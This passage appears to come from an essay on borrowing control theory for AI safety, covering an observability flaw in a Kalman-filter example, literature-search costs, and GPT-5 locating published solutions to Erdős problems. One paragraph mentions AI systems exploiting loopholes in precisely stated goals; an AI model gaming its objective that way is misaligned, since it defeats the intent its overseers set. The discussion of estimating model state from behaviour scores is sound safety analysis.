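Perrier's toy example shows how hard the modelling step is. In it, training adjusts a model's weights, which also drift through random noise, and a Kalman filter estimates them from a single score of the model's behaviour. Suppose there are two weights and the score is their sum plus some measurement noise. If one weight rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the score does not change, so the change cannot be detected from any record of scores. With independent noise in each weight, uncertainty about their difference grows at every step, and the steady-state filter used in the example does not exist. Kalman's companion test for observability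 detects this problem. Developers have the weights and could read them directly, but they would still need to know how billions of weights determine behaviour. The example assumes that this relationship is known and linear.

Perrier also considers the objection that a system will tend to exploit the loopholes in any precisely stated goal. Perrier replies that every optimisation method faces this problem, and that control theory at least lets designers prepare for the worst case. But a worst-case design covers only the errors its designer thought to include.

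Reading across fields also takes time. Suppose searching an unfamiliar literature takes 40 hours and has a one in ten chance of finding a result that saves 100 hours of work. The expected saving is only 10 hours, so a researcher does better to skip the search and risk deriving a known result again. The calculation changes if the older work contains a warning that would prevent an accident, but the people the accident would harm usually have no say in how the researcher spends those 40 hours.

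A new derivation can help confirm the older result, as Merton argued, but only if someone later compares the two. The new result is sometimes also more general. Simchowitz and Foster, for example, weakened the requirement from controllability to stabilisability.

Both sides can be right about different systems. A researcher who puts a learned controller in a car has little excuse for ignoring barrier functions. For a language model, borrowing questions from control theory may be more useful at present than borrowing its methods. Examples include what researchers can infer from the measurements and whether the feedback loop amplifies errors.

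### Letting machines search

AI could change whether reading another field's literature is worth a researcher's time. In October 2025 the mathematicians Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney used GPT-5 to search for work on problems posed by Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. They found published solutions to ten of them. An OpenAI executive presented these as new solutions until Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution.

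This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from pure mathematics, where problems often have short, exact statements. No comparable test appears to have been published for control theory and machine learning safety. One could take the main theorems from papers with known precursors, remove the original vocabulary, give them to a model, and see how often it finds the older result. The testers would have to choose papers whose connection to the older result nobody has discussed in print, because the model may already have read any published comparison.

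If such a search took one hour instead of 40, with the same chance of success, the expected saving of 10 hours would easily justify it. Someone would still have to compare the assumptions, since a search that treated the two meanings of controllability as the same would mislead researchers. Models that help write proofs also create a new risk, because they may reproduce an argument from an old paper without citing it. A user who doesn't know the paper will have no reason to look for it.
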